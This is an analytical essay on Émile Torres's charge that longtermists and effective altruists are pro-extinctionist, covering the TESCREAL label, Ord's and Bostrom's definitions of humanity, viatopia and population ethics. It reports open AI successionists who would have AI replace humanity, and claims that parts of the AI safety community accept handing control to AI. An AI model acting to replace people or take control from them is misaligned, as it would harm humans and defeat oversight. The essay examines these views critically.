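# How Effective Altruists and Longtermist Philosophers Answered the Charge of Pro-Extinctionism

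## What is the charge of pro-extinctionism, and whom does it cover?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reason to find how to do the most good, and acts on the results. Its members' work includes buying malaria nets and trying to prevent engineered pandemics. Many are longtermists, who hold that making the far future go better is among the most important moral tasks we face today. The two best-known books on longtermism are Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) and William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Longtermists write a great deal about existential risk, a term that the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2002. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or otherwise, and an existential risk as the risk of such a catastrophe. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would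 be an existential catastrophe, even if humanity survived.

The philosopher Émile P. Torres was active in effective altruist and longtermist circles from 2009 to 2019, as Torres (2026) recounts in *The Media Is Failing Us*, and has since turned against them. Torres argues that when longtermists warn of "human extinction", they do not mean the disappearance of *Homo sapiens*. According to Torres, they would accept that outcome, and perhaps welcome it, if our species were replaced by posthumans, who could be modified biological beings, uploaded minds or AIs. Torres calls this outlook pro-extinctionism. The charge is surprising because longtermists rank extinction among the worst events imaginable, and it depends on what they mean by the word.

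### Three senses of "extinction"

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, released a one-sentence statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton signed it. Torres responded twelve days later in the magazine Salon with *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (2023), which distinguishes three things "extinction" might mean.

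Terminal extinction means that *Homo sapiens* disappears forever, with or without successors. A successor here is whatever comes after us, so an AI that killed everyone and went on making paperclips would be one. Final extinction means that *Homo sapiens* disappears forever and leaves no successors. Normative extinction means that we leave successors that lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

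| What happens | Terminal | Final | Normative |
|---|---|---|---|
| An asteroid kills everyone and nothing takes our place | yes | yes | no |
| A paperclip-making AI kills everyone and carries on | yes | no | yes |
| Machines without consciousness replace humans | yes | no | yes |
| Conscious, flourishing posthumans replace humans | yes | no | no |

With the terms in place, the argument in Salon runs roughly as follows:

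1. "Human extinction" has several senses, and most people who hear the phrase take it in the terminal one.
2. Longtermists use "humanity" for *Homo sapiens* together with any suitable successors, as Ord's definition does.
3. On that usage humanity survives wherever suitable successors survive, so only final and normative extinction are existential catastrophes.
4. When longtermists warn of human extinction, then, they are warning of those two.
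5. Their warnings therefore do not show that they care whether *Homo sapiens* itself survives.

The dispute is about the case in the bottom row of the table. In the other three cases, Torres and the longtermists agree that something terrible has happened, whatever they call it.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is a conclusion about evidence. It does not support Torres's stronger claim that the people in question "do not, ultimately, care about terminal extinction". "Existential catastrophe" is a technical term for a permanent kind of loss. A pandemic that killed a billion people, and from which civilisation recovered, would not be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense, but nobody would infer that Ord is unconcerned about it. Similarly, a longtermist could deny that replacement by flourishing posthumans destroys humanity's potential and still think it a grave wrong, especially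 if people died in the process or never agreed to it. Torres's own work leaves room for this position. In *Cuatro conceptos clave en la ética existencial del cuidado de la salud* (AMA Journal of Ethics, 2025), Torres distinguishes going extinct from being extinct and warns that different senses of "human extinction" can yield contradictory verdicts.

It is also unclear whom premise 2 covers. Torres grants that not everyone who signed the statement belongs to the movement. The argument gives no reason to doubt that signatories without longtermist commitments meant "extinction" in its ordinary sense.

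Torres relies on quotations to get from "their warnings don't show that they care" to "they don't care", but the quotations express different attitudes. Ord writes that reaching our full potential would likely mean "being transformed into something beyond the humanity of today". Bostrom writes that permanently ruling out such a change might itself be an existential catastrophe. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that he "cheerfully concludes" that humans have less than a century left, and he suggested ways to speed up their end. Moravec is looking forward to the end of the species, while Ord and Bostrom want to keep the possibility of transformation open. Much of the dispute concerns how different these attitudes are.

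### How the charge grew

Torres was attacking longtermism before the argument took this form. Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (2024), quotes Torres's 2021 proposal "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation". Torres argued that technology is far more likely to cause our extinction than to help us leave Earth before the Sun makes it uninhabitable in about a billion years. Both sides of that dispute wanted to avoid extinction, but they disagreed about whose approach made it more likely. The argument that longtermists mean something else by "extinction" became prominent in 2023.

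By then Torres had a name for the people concerned, the acronym TESCREAL, coined in late 2022 while working with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. It stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The term spread quickly. Four days after the Salon piece, Torres (2023) reported in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had for a while listed "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile.

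The academic paper on the label, published in the journal First Monday in April 2024, makes a different accusation. Gebru and Torres argue that the ideals behind much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with broad, human-level or greater ability, are rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They say that AGI's builders share attitudes with those eugenicists, and that talk of "safety" helps the builders evade accountability. A reader could accept all of this without taking a view on whether longtermists want *Homo sapiens* replaced. Torres makes that accusation mainly in magazine essays and in the book *Human Extinction*, which counts at least six types of extinction.

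Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, later brought the two accusations together in response to an interview with the investor Peter Thiel. Ross Douthat of the New York Times asked Thiel whether the human race should endure. Thiel hesitated for a long time, said yes, and then spoke of wanting people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. Torres compares that ambition with the aims of the eugenicists. The interview is weak evidence that Thiel wants extinction, since he answered yes and went on to describe the transformation of existing people.

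In 2024, in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, Torres called transhumanists and longtermists "mostly indifferent" to the extinction of *Homo sapiens*, and said that only some of them favoured it. In June 2025, in Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, Torres gave the name extinction neutralists to those who do not mind whether *Homo sapiens* survives once posthumans exist. Pro-extinctionists, in the form at issue here, think that successors should replace our species. Torres holds that nearly all TESCREALists fall somewhere between the two, and gives Ord as an example, while conceding that Ord never says that our species should die out once posthumans exist.

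That is a real concession, but Torres withdraws most of it in the same essay. Torres argues that neutralism is practically indistinguishable from pro-extinctionism, because posthumans in charge of the world would have every reason to stop spending scarce resources on us. Torres also writes that TESCREALists are "no less set on eliminating our species" than the efilists, a fringe group who want all life to end. But someone who does not mind whether our species is eliminated is not set on eliminating it. Torres's case for describing Ord as set on it depends on a forecast of how posthumans would behave. If the forecast is right, it is a good objection to Ord's hopes, but it is not evidence of what he hopes for.

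The newest version of the charge, Torres's *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), explicitly describes a two-step agenda: create or become posthumans, then let them replace humanity. Torres acknowledges that a person can accept the first step and refuse the second, and calls this the "coexistence view", as opposed to the "replacement view" of outright pro-extinctionists. Torres then dismisses coexistence as wholly implausible, because posthumans would find us useless and in the way. The disagreement with someone like Ord is therefore largely about an empirical question, whether coexistence could last. Against others, Torres also cites views they have reportedly expressed. In Torres's account, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested that there may be ethical reasons not to keep biological humans going. If that account is fair, Yudkowsky is closer to the replacement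 view than Ord is.

Torres wrote near the end of the 2025 Truthdig essay that our species should survive and flourish. The 2024 essay gives a more exact position. Torres wrote there that real humanists oppose any posthumans replacing or marginalising our species "within the next few centuries or millennia", but accepted that *Homo sapiens* must disappear in the very long run. A longtermist who expected the transformation of humanity to take a hundred thousand years would therefore pass this test. Torres would presumably reply, as in Salon, that many of the people in question hope to see the change begin within their own lifetimes.

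### Does TESCREAL name one creed?

The charge covers so many people because of the TESCREAL acronym, so it matters whether those people share a view. Brennan's essay in the magazine Asterisk, the most substantial reply on this point, begins by conceding that many arguments in Silicon Valley rest on assumptions that outsiders miss: that human minds are nothing special, that the future will soon get very strange, that AI will do much to decide its course, and that intelligences descended from humanity can and should spread across the stars. Brennan suggests that someone explaining American politics to a medieval peasant would begin with what Republicans and Democrats have in common, and that the TESCREAL concept can similarly show outsiders what these groups share.

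Yet Republicans and Democrats belong to different parties. Brennan's main example is the contrast between Yudkowsky and Andreessen, both of whom Torres and Gebru count as TESCREALists. Yudkowsky believes that nobody currently knows how to build an artificial general intelligence that won't wipe out humanity, and wants AI research paused indefinitely. Andreessen believes AI will be the most beneficial invention in history and that those who delay it are to blame for deaths. Brennan thinks Torres confuses the premises behind a conversation with the beliefs of the people having it, and writes as though anyone who holds one of the seven ideas holds them all. It is not unusual for an effective altruist to worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism or extropianism.

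This is a good objection to the label, but it barely addresses the charge of pro-extinctionism. Most of the essay answers a different complaint, that longtermists would sacrifice people alive now for the sake of trillions who might live later. Brennan replies that climate policy also asks present people to pay for future ones, that large EA funders split their money between the two, and that Torres has found little evidence of anyone acting on the more alarming thought experiments. The essay hardly discusses whether *Homo sapiens* ought to have a place in the far future. When it comes close, Brennan concedes that the TESCREAList vision includes "the creation of nonhuman minds that transcend their creators" and that many people find this vision unappealing, and says the real disagreement with Torres is about what utopia should look like. Torres could accept all of these points.

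Torres has since defended the acronym at length in *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, presenting it as a term of intellectual history. Torres argues that nobody can fully explain the race to build artificial superintelligence without referring to all seven ideologies, and challenges "TESCREAL deniers like Seth Lazar", a philosopher who works on AI, to try. Even if Lazar failed, that would not establish the charge of pro-extinctionism, because all seven movements could have contributed to the race while disagreeing about whether humans should survive its outcome.

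The more useful part of the defence changes who counts as a TESCREAList. In Salon, the term covered anyone who accepted more than one of the seven ideologies, which would include almost any longtermist effective altruist. In Torres's later essay, a TESCREAList must believe that we ought to create one or more posthuman species. This answers Brennan's example of the effective altruist who fears AI and has no interest in transhumanism, by excluding such a person. The narrower rule still requires only the first of Torres's two steps.

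The essay opens with an imaginary Silicon Valley party that shows how broad the rule is. One guest would not oppose a superintelligence slaughtering every human on Earth if worthy successors required it. Another would let anyone who wished become digital and leave everyone else to live in peace. Torres describes the differences among the guests as relatively small variations on a single vision. That may well be true of their cosmology, but these two guests hold nearly opposite views on whether *Homo sapiens* should go on existing.

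Readers on the forum LessWrong raised other doubts in the comments under *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*. One asked why Torres did not just say "posthumanists". Torres called the point fair but answered that the word already means something else in academic writing. Another concluded that the label works as an accusation, citing the admission that Torres and Gebru had introduced it for people they saw as dangerous and "deeply problematic". A third disputed the claim that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist and guessed that the share was 5 to 10 percent of adults there and under 20 percent of tech employees, though neither side cited a survey.

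### The open successionists

Some people openly favour replacing humanity, so their position doesn't have to be inferred. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), by Sigal Samuel, describes an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Its organiser, the AI market researcher Dan Faggella, wants to build a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to take our place. Samuel calls people who think this way AI successionists. They regard AI as humanity's rightful heir and would hand over the world to it even if we went extinct as a result. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. A researcher at one of the big AI companies cheerfully told Samuel that it would be all right if humans did not survive, because AIs had learned from human text.

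Torres's description, as it stands, also fits others who have stated such views under their own names. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, said in Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) that biological extinction was "not the point", because human understanding and consciousness could go on "without meat humans". Google's co-founder Larry Page has called digital life the desirable next step in cosmic evolution. The philosopher Derek Shiller has argued in print for engineering our own extinction so that artificial creatures with better lives can replace us.

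But the successionists in Vox also think it wrong to align AIs with human values, which sets them against the longtermists who work on AI safety, whose whole task is alignment. Torres accepts that the two camps are at odds but draws the opposite lesson, arguing that to speak only of AI successionism hides the larger number of people who reject it because they want posthumans to be "extensions of us", people who have merged with machines or uploaded their minds. Torres cites Altman, who has said that merging is how we will survive superintelligence, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has written that uploads might one day help humanity transcend its physical limits. Torres adds that Amodei would probably never say in public that our species should die out, so the charge against him, like the one against Ord, rests on inference. Elon Musk is harder to place. In October 2026 he posted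 that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". According to Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, many readers took this as a call to replace humanity, though Musk's wording leaves open what should happen to the bootloader afterwards.

It is hard to say how common the open view is among effective altruists and AI safety researchers. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who has described meeting its adherents, said they were few but held "stations of great influence", according to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*. The LessWrong essay *Why I am not a successionist* rejects the view but lends Torres some support, since its author, an insider, believes that a large fraction of the AI safety community endorses replacement by a sufficiently aligned AI. The essay gives no count to back up this impression.

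The closest figure to a count of pro-extinctionists is an estimate of support for handing control to AI. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, says it is mainstream in effective altruism to think that humanity should hand control to an all-powerful AI. He cites an estimate by the writer Ruxandra Teslo that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community agrees. The figure is startling if it is roughly right, but losing control of the future is not extinction in any of Torres's senses. People who expect a handover also need not welcome it. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes an employee of a large AI lab who expected to live under a benevolent machine. He said he would have preferred a different outcome, but this one was much better than his worst fear, that everyone might die.

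## Does keeping a posthuman future possible mean wanting humans replaced?

Torres's case against Ord rests largely on two remarks in *The Precipice*. Ord predicts that fulfilling our potential would likely transform us, and he warns that "forever preserving humanity as it is now may also squander our legacy" and give up the greater part of our potential. Torres pairs these remarks with Bostrom's similar warning against permanently ruling out such a change.

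These remarks are fairly mild on their own, since people can change a great deal without dying out, and some could change while others stayed as they are. The remarks look worse given whom Ord and Bostrom include in "humanity".

### Whom "humanity" includes

Ord writes that if we ever "give rise to new kinds of moral agents", his definition of humanity should include them. A moral agent is a being that can recognise moral reasons and act on them. Convergence Analysis, a research group, quotes this passage and Ord's reasons for focusing on humans in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Ord wants to leave room for the value of other animals, the environment and successors to *Homo sapiens*, but he puts humans at the centre because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons and arguments. If we fail, nobody we know of will be left to push the world towards what is best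 or just.

On this explanation, humans matter to the definition because of a role that other beings might also be able to fill. Ord described this role on a Future of Life Institute podcast about his book *The Precipice* (2020). He pointed out that chimpanzees will not set out to save other species from extinction. In about a billion years the Earth will become uninhabitable and practically every other species will die, and only humanity could help them survive longer. An AI that cared about saving other species could presumably do this as well as we could.

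Under Bostrom's older definition, an existential risk threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely, or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential for desirable development. He thinks the things worth valuing need not be limited to one biological species. Our descendants might alter themselves so much that they could no longer interbreed with people like us, and this "need not be in any sense a catastrophe".

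The two definitions give different answers in odd cases. If humans died out and another animal evolved intelligence millions of years later, Earth would again have intelligent life of its own, but Ord told the Future of Life Institute that he does not want to count that. Convergence Analysis therefore reads his definition as covering humanity "or its descendants". So descent matters to Ord, but requiring it does little to protect our species, because an AI that we built and that then got rid of us would also be our descendant.

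The philosopher Hilary Greaves does not even require that our successors descend from us. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) begins with the proposal that an existential catastrophe is the extinction of the human species, which is close to what Torres calls terminal extinction. Greaves rejects it, partly because our species must die out eventually and partly because successors could carry on what made us special. Those successors might be genetically enhanced posthumans, AIs, or even a competitor species that had mutated and taken over. If they were intelligent and sentient, their takeover need not be a catastrophe "from the impartial point of view". She contrasts that point of view with one that has special concern for humans, from which the same takeover could be a disaster. In a footnote she allows that a takeover by AI without sentience might also be acceptable, if the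 AI went on to create many beings with good lives. Greaves does not present any of this as a reply to Torres.

Torres is right about the definitions, then. Ord, Bostrom and Greaves all allow *Homo sapiens* to disappear without an existential catastrophe. Ord said explicitly in the interview that we might create "digital beings to replace us", and that he would count them as long as they could fulfil our potential. He would not count successors that had very little value.

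The interview also gives some support to Torres's complaint that the public misunderstands what longtermists mean. Ord said he had not wanted the prospect of great change to distract readers, who might ask why they should care about a future that belonged to "some other things". The host, Lucas Perry, approved of the plainer language and said that talking about Earth-originating intelligent life uses up "weirdness points". Ord hardly hid his view, since the book explains that "humanity" includes successors. But a reader who missed the explanation could finish the book thinking it was about the survival of *Homo sapiens*.

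### A choice for later generations

The main reply to Torres is that longtermists want to keep the choice of a posthuman future open, without prescribing how anyone should make it. Haydn Belfield's Forum post *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* (2021) makes this argument. Belfield concedes that many of Torres's criticisms of Bostrom "strike true", and that Bostrom certainly regards a future of enhancement and space settlement as desirable. But he thinks Ord freed longtermism from that commitment by defining existential catastrophe as the loss of potential and by proposing a long reflection, a period in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, works out its values before doing anything irreversible.

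According to Belfield, proponents of the long reflection want no transhumanist enhancement and no substantial settlement of space until the reflection ends. Humanity might then decide never to become posthuman and never to leave Earth. He writes that longtermists would not necessarily see this as destroying humanity's potential, but as "simply one choice as to how to spend that potential".

Ord's word "squander" seems at odds with the idea that staying human is a legitimate use of humanity's potential. The two can be reconciled, because humanity could "never" become posthuman in two ways. Every generation might consider enhancement and decline it, leaving the next free to choose differently. Or one generation might make enhancement permanently impossible, taking the decision away from everyone who comes later. Only in the second case has humanity locked itself into its present form. Ord might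 still think humanity was wasting its opportunities in the first case, but it would not have destroyed its potential.

Avital Balwit's *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* (2021), also on the Forum, applies this reading to the disputed passages. Balwit notes that Bostrom objects to "permanent foreclosure" and Ord to preserving humanity "forever", and she takes both to be warning against lock-in, meaning decisions that future people would find hard to reverse. Her example is a worldwide totalitarian regime whose surveillance prevents anyone from ever breaking free. She writes that longtermists agree much more about what to avoid than about what to aim for, and that some would be content if humanity kept its bodies and flourished for the next billion years on a more peaceful and equal Earth.

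This is the natural reading of the two sentences, but the same argument should also apply to human extinction. If permanent preservation is bad because it removes an option forever, then the death of the last *Homo sapiens* is bad too, because nobody could then choose to live as a human unless posthumans were able and willing to bring the species back. A longtermist who accepted this would have a reason to ensure that some humans remained, and Torres would have much less to object to.

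Balwit also writes that transhumanism is "in my experience, a fringe view within longtermism". She cites no survey, and it is unclear which view she means. A few lines later she describes transhumanism in its most basic form as an extension of medicine, aimed at longer and healthier lives, and it would be surprising if most longtermists rejected that. She probably means that the more ambitious ideas are rare. Even so, Torres's argument is about what the movement's most influential writers have written, and they could shape its goals even if their views are not typical of its members.

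The best evidence for the reply is Ord's interview, which predates both posts. He said that unless we work hard to preserve *Homo sapiens*, evolution will turn our descendants into something else. We might make that effort, he said, if we decided that we would "lose something absolutely terrible" by changing, or we might let evolution continue or direct it with genetic engineering. He hoped that we would decide carefully "rather than just going gung-ho", and said that a catastrophic decision to change would be another existential risk. Ord isn't neutral, however. He expects us to become something else, and he raised the possibility that we are like a caterpillar that really should become a butterfly. He thinks there is a right answer, leaves it to future generations to find, and seems to suspect that it involves a great deal of change.

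Belfield and Balwit both answered work that Torres published before Torres distinguished terminal from final extinction in 2023. No longtermist seems to have published a reply that directly addresses the distinction.

### From the long reflection to viatopia

Much of this defence depends on the long reflection, which Balwit admits is an idealisation that may never happen. MacAskill, who promoted the idea with Ord, has since described it as one proposal for what a "viatopia" might look like. MacAskill (2025) introduces this term in *Better Futures* for a state of the world in which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever those turn out to be. In a viatopia, existential risk would plausibly be very low, many moral points of view could flourish, and people would make major decisions thoughtfully and reflectively. MacAskill thinks we have almost no idea what the best futures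 would be, and that committing to a particular vision today would be a great mistake.

MacAskill explained the idea more fully in *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. He argues that we can put humanity in a good position without knowing where it should end up, just as a teenager who doesn't know what to do with their life can still see that a good education will keep their options open. His provisional list of helpful conditions includes keeping a wide variety of futures possible. The Forum posts gave a less developed version of this reply.

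Viatopia, though, gives *Homo sapiens* less protection than the long reflection did, in two respects. The first is that it may allow less time for thought. In a note to the newsletter version of Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill writes that the reflection might not need to last very long, because superintelligence would make so much more thinking possible. Belfield could tell Torres that nobody would begin enhancing people until humanity had thought the matter through. That assurance is weaker if the thinking is over quickly and machines do most of it.

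The other question is who does the steering. In the same notes, MacAskill defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A society with a 60 percent chance of such an outcome and a 40 percent chance of a worthless one would qualify, even if all its members were AIs. MacAskill would not find this case absurd, since he notes in *Better Futures* that we could reach a near-best future if AI systems with the right moral views ran society. Optionality in this sense belongs to society as a whole and doesn't guarantee any particular person the option of remaining human.

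Some versions of viatopia would do better. MacAskill mentions the philosopher Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which different communities pursue different ideals, anyone may leave, and no community may impose its vision on another. Under those rules, a community of unmodified humans could last as long as its members wanted, at least if much more powerful neighbours kept to the rules.

### Dying out by choice and by force

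Suppose the long reflection goes well. Over several centuries, most people become posthuman while a minority stay as they are. The minority shrinks as its children choose enhancement, and the last unmodified humans die of old age, having decided not to have children. In a second case, the minority wants to continue, but the posthumans buy up its land and cut off its supplies until none of its members can raise a family. The posthuman civilisation is equally rich, happy and long-lived in both cases.

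In both cases, humanity goes terminally but not finally extinct. Most people would find the peaceful case sad at worst and the violent one a terrible crime. Ord's definition, taken literally, does not distinguish them. He explained in the interview that our potential is the value of the best worlds we could realistically bring about. Suppose the best future open to humanity before the transition is worth 100. The posthumans can still reach 100 in the peaceful case and perhaps 99.9 in the violent one, because the wrong they did is a small part of a history that may run for billions of years. Since the posthumans count as humanity, humanity has kept nearly all of its potential, so by Ord's definition there has been no existential catastrophe.

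Ord could reply that beings that starve out a weaker minority may not be very responsive to moral reasons, so we should doubt that they would go on to build one of the best futures. Greaves makes room for this doubt by suggesting that a definition based on potential, properly understood, is equivalent to one based on expected value. The expected value of a future run by such beings is surely lower. But on this reply, the crime matters mainly as evidence of how the posthumans would behave later. If we somehow learned that they would behave perfectly from then on, the objection would disappear, even though they had starved people to death.

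A more promising idea is that how a future comes about counts toward its value. In the notes to Forethought's newsletter essay, MacAskill treats a society's whole history as its outcome, so one could hold that no future reached by a bad process is near-best. His example is a dictator who seizes power and then does good with it. On this view, the violent case could fall well below 100, and the more weight one gives to the process, the closer the case comes to an existential catastrophe. MacAskill allows for this view but does not adopt it, and in *Better Futures* he sets aside whether a great future must come about through a just or legitimate process.

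Ord uses a phrase that might also exclude successors who killed us. He told the interviewer that he sometimes writes of humanity "or our rightful heirs", and someone who murders for an inheritance is not a rightful heir. But when he explained which digital successors he would count, his test was whether they could fulfil our potential, and he did not mention how they came to replace us.

Ord could still condemn the violent case as murder, even if it isn't an existential catastrophe. MacAskill likewise writes that he doesn't claim we should always maximise the good, whatever the means. But the example shows that appealing to humanity's potential isn't a sufficient reply. To assure people that nobody will force them out, longtermists also need a principle about consent or rights, and they need to say that it would still apply once posthumans were in charge.

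They would also have to decide what counts as consent. In a third version, nobody touches the minority's land, but posthumans are so much better at everything that unmodified humans cannot earn a living, and most of them accept enhancement for that reason. Humanity as a whole has then chosen enhancement, although many individuals had little choice. Something like this is quite likely if Torres is right that posthumans would stop spending resources on us.

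### Would a different definition help?

The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns has proposed a definition on which replacement would always end humanity. Finneron-Burns's paper *'Humanity'*, for the journal *The Monist*, begins with cases in which people survive but humanity arguably doesn't. In one, a catastrophe leaves a man and a woman who can barely feed themselves and can never rebuild the population. In another, a virus removes everyone's ability to reason. If we think humanity is over in these cases, we must care about what people can do, such as reasoning, making art and living well, as well as about the existence of human bodies.

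She argues that uploaded minds or conscious AIs might do all of these things, so if humanity consists only of its abilities, it could continue without a single human. She thinks Ord "might" accept this and that Bostrom plainly does, and concludes that such thinkers do not seem to be concerned about humans at all, only about what humans have or could do. That goes too far in Ord's case, because he is concerned about humans as individuals, whatever he thinks about the species. He said in the interview that the most obvious reasons to prevent an existential catastrophe lie in the present, because it would be terrible for everyone alive at the time.

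Finneron-Burns would define humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. To explain why bodies matter, she borrows a distinction from the philosopher Bernard Williams. From a cosmic point of view, it may make no difference whether humans or robots write symphonies, but it can matter to us because we feel kinship with our own kind. One could object that people might also feel kinship with an uploaded grandmother. Still, Finneron-Burns's definition captures something many people believe. On her account, the survival of intelligent life without humans would be no better than human extinction.

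By Finneron-Burns's definition, humanity ends in both the peaceful case and the violent one, while by Ord's it ends in neither, so neither definition separates the two cases. The cases differ in how the posthumans treat the last humans, which no definition of "humanity" is likely to capture.

Permitting an outcome does not generally mean favouring it, and the peaceful case is also the better test of this. A person can oppose a ban on emigration without wanting the country to empty. Ord goes further than opposing a ban, since he thinks that staying as we are forever might waste most of what we could achieve. But that is a reason to want some people to change, or to want humanity as a whole to develop. Either wish would be met if unmodified humans lived on alongside the rest, and nothing in the disputed passages requires them to disappear.

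Torres's milder label, extinction neutralism, is harder to rebut, because Ord's definition treats a future with only posthumans the same as an equally good one that also includes humans. Ord himself may not be indifferent between them. He said that we might lose something absolutely terrible by changing, which he would not have said if he were sure that the survival of *Homo sapiens* didn't matter. But the remark was brief and conditional, and it concerned what humanity might decide together. It leaves open how much he thinks the majority would owe to a few people who wanted to stay human.

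## Do longtermist views on population and digital beings favour replacing humans?

A longtermist could leave the posthuman question to later generations and still hold a theory of value that implies humans ought to be replaced. Suppose that a world is better the more wellbeing it contains, and that digital beings (minds that run on computers) could get far more wellbeing than humans do from the same land and energy. Any resources humans use would then do more good if digital beings used them. Whether longtermists must accept that humans ought to be replaced depends on population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist.

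MacAskill calls population ethics "crucial for longtermism" because it affects how we should evaluate the end of civilisation. Schliesser (2023), in *Good Breeding, Population Ethics and all that*, quotes this remark and finds it odd, since someone could want civilisation to last for the sake of the arts and sciences without adding up anybody's wellbeing. That is true, so longtermism as such doesn't imply any particular view about population. But MacAskill's own case for longtermism relies heavily on the idea that creating good lives is good.

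### Are new lives good?

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill rejects the common view that it is good to make people happy but neutral to make more happy people. He draws on an argument from the philosopher John Broome. Suppose a couple could have no child, a child whose wellbeing would be 50, or a different child whose wellbeing would be 90. If adding a child is neutral, either world with a child is exactly as good as the world without one, so the two must be equally good. But the world with the happier child is clearly better, so adding a child can't always be neutral.

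One could resist the argument by saying that the childless world and the other two cannot be ranked, so that none is better and they aren't exactly equal either. In the *End Notes* to *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill says he sets this possibility aside to keep the discussion manageable. The argument therefore depends on the assumption that we can always compare two populations.

The endnotes also estimate how easily our actions change who exists. If each person conceives one child in a lifetime, there is about one conception for every 29,000 days lived. A policy that slightly alters the day of 29,000 people will therefore affect the timing of about one conception, and even a small change in timing is enough to produce a different child. A morality that covered only people who will exist whatever we do would leave out nearly everyone in the distant future.

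So far this is an argument for more people, not for a different kind. To illustrate the size of the future, MacAskill estimates that a human population like today's would add up to about 50 quadrillion people over another 500 million years. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* asks why he stops there, since settling a supercluster of galaxies could bring the total to 100 nonillion, a 1 followed by 32 zeros. MacAskill also argues for having children, as Schliesser notes, but opposes government restrictions on contraception and abortion.

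Two other passages look worse for MacAskill out of context. One is in the endnotes to *What We Owe the Future*, which mention a "population of AI workers" that might grow faster than the human population. But the endnote is discussing economic growth, and an "AI worker" there is any system that can substitute for human labour. The phrase implies nothing about whether such systems have wellbeing or should replace humans.

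The other passage, which Torres quotes, is about wild animals. MacAskill thinks it plausible, though uncertain, that their lives are on average worse than nothing. If so, he writes, the expansion of *Homo sapiens* has been good from the animals' own perspective, since it has probably reduced their numbers. MacAskill thus judges the loss of animals by the wellbeing in their lives, and someone could apply the same test to humans. But in this passage he counts human expansion as a benefit.

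### Two worlds compared

On the total view, one outcome is better than another if it contains more total wellbeing. For example, World A might have 10 billion humans, each with a wellbeing of 100, and World B might have 10 trillion digital beings, each with a wellbeing of 10. Zero is a life that is neither good nor bad for the one who lives it. World B is then better on this view because it contains a hundred times as much total wellbeing, although every life in it is much worse.

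The total view implies that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of happier humans, whatever the larger population consists of. The philosopher Derek Parfit called the version in which both populations are human the Repugnant Conclusion. O'Brien points out in *Totalism, Animals, and the Repugnant Conclusion* that the larger population could instead consist of animals.

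The critical-level view and the average view both avoid it. On the critical-level view, a life adds value only if its wellbeing is above a set level, and a life below that level makes the world worse, even if it is worth living. The average view ranks populations by their average wellbeing.

| View | World A | World B | Better world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 1 trillion | 100 trillion | B |
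| Critical level of 12 | 0.88 trillion | −20 trillion | A |
| Critical level of 6 | 0.94 trillion | 40 trillion | B |
| Average view | 100 | 10 | A |

The third row matters because of how MacAskill handles moral uncertainty. He weighs rival theories by how likely they are to be true rather than relying on the total view alone, which leads him to something like a critical-level view with a low level. Suppose someone gives equal credence to the total view and to a critical level of 12. If both theories measure wellbeing on the same scale, averaging them means acting as though the critical level were 6, and World B then wins by more than 40 to 1. World A wins only if this person is at least 83 percent confident in the critical level of 12, so giving weight to rival views in this way does little to favour humans.

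A critical level also prevents only beings with mediocre lives from outweighing us. If the digital beings' wellbeing rises from 10 to 12.1, World B is better even with a critical level of 12. The digital beings that philosophers have in mind would have much better lives than ours.

The average view has some intuitive support. The endnotes to *What We Owe the Future* describe a survey comparing a civilisation of 4,000 people at a wellbeing of 60 with one of 6,000 people at 40. Total wellbeing is the same in both, but respondents on average preferred the smaller, happier civilisation. MacAskill objects that the average view can favour creating miserable lives. On one version of the view, if ten million people were going to have lives at −100, adding ten billion more at −99.9 would be an improvement.

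Anyone worried about replacement has a further reason to avoid the average view. If digital beings had a wellbeing of 101 and humans had 100, our presence would lower the average, and the world would be better without us even if we took nothing from them. But on the total view, a world containing both populations in the example is better than World B, because it has 101 trillion units of wellbeing instead of 100 trillion. Our disappearance would therefore improve the world on the total view only if we were using something that others could use better.

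Person-affecting views seem to offer humans more protection. In the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan, morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". If moving to World B would ruin the lives of existing humans, their loss counts against the move, and creating 10 trillion new beings doesn't count in its favour.

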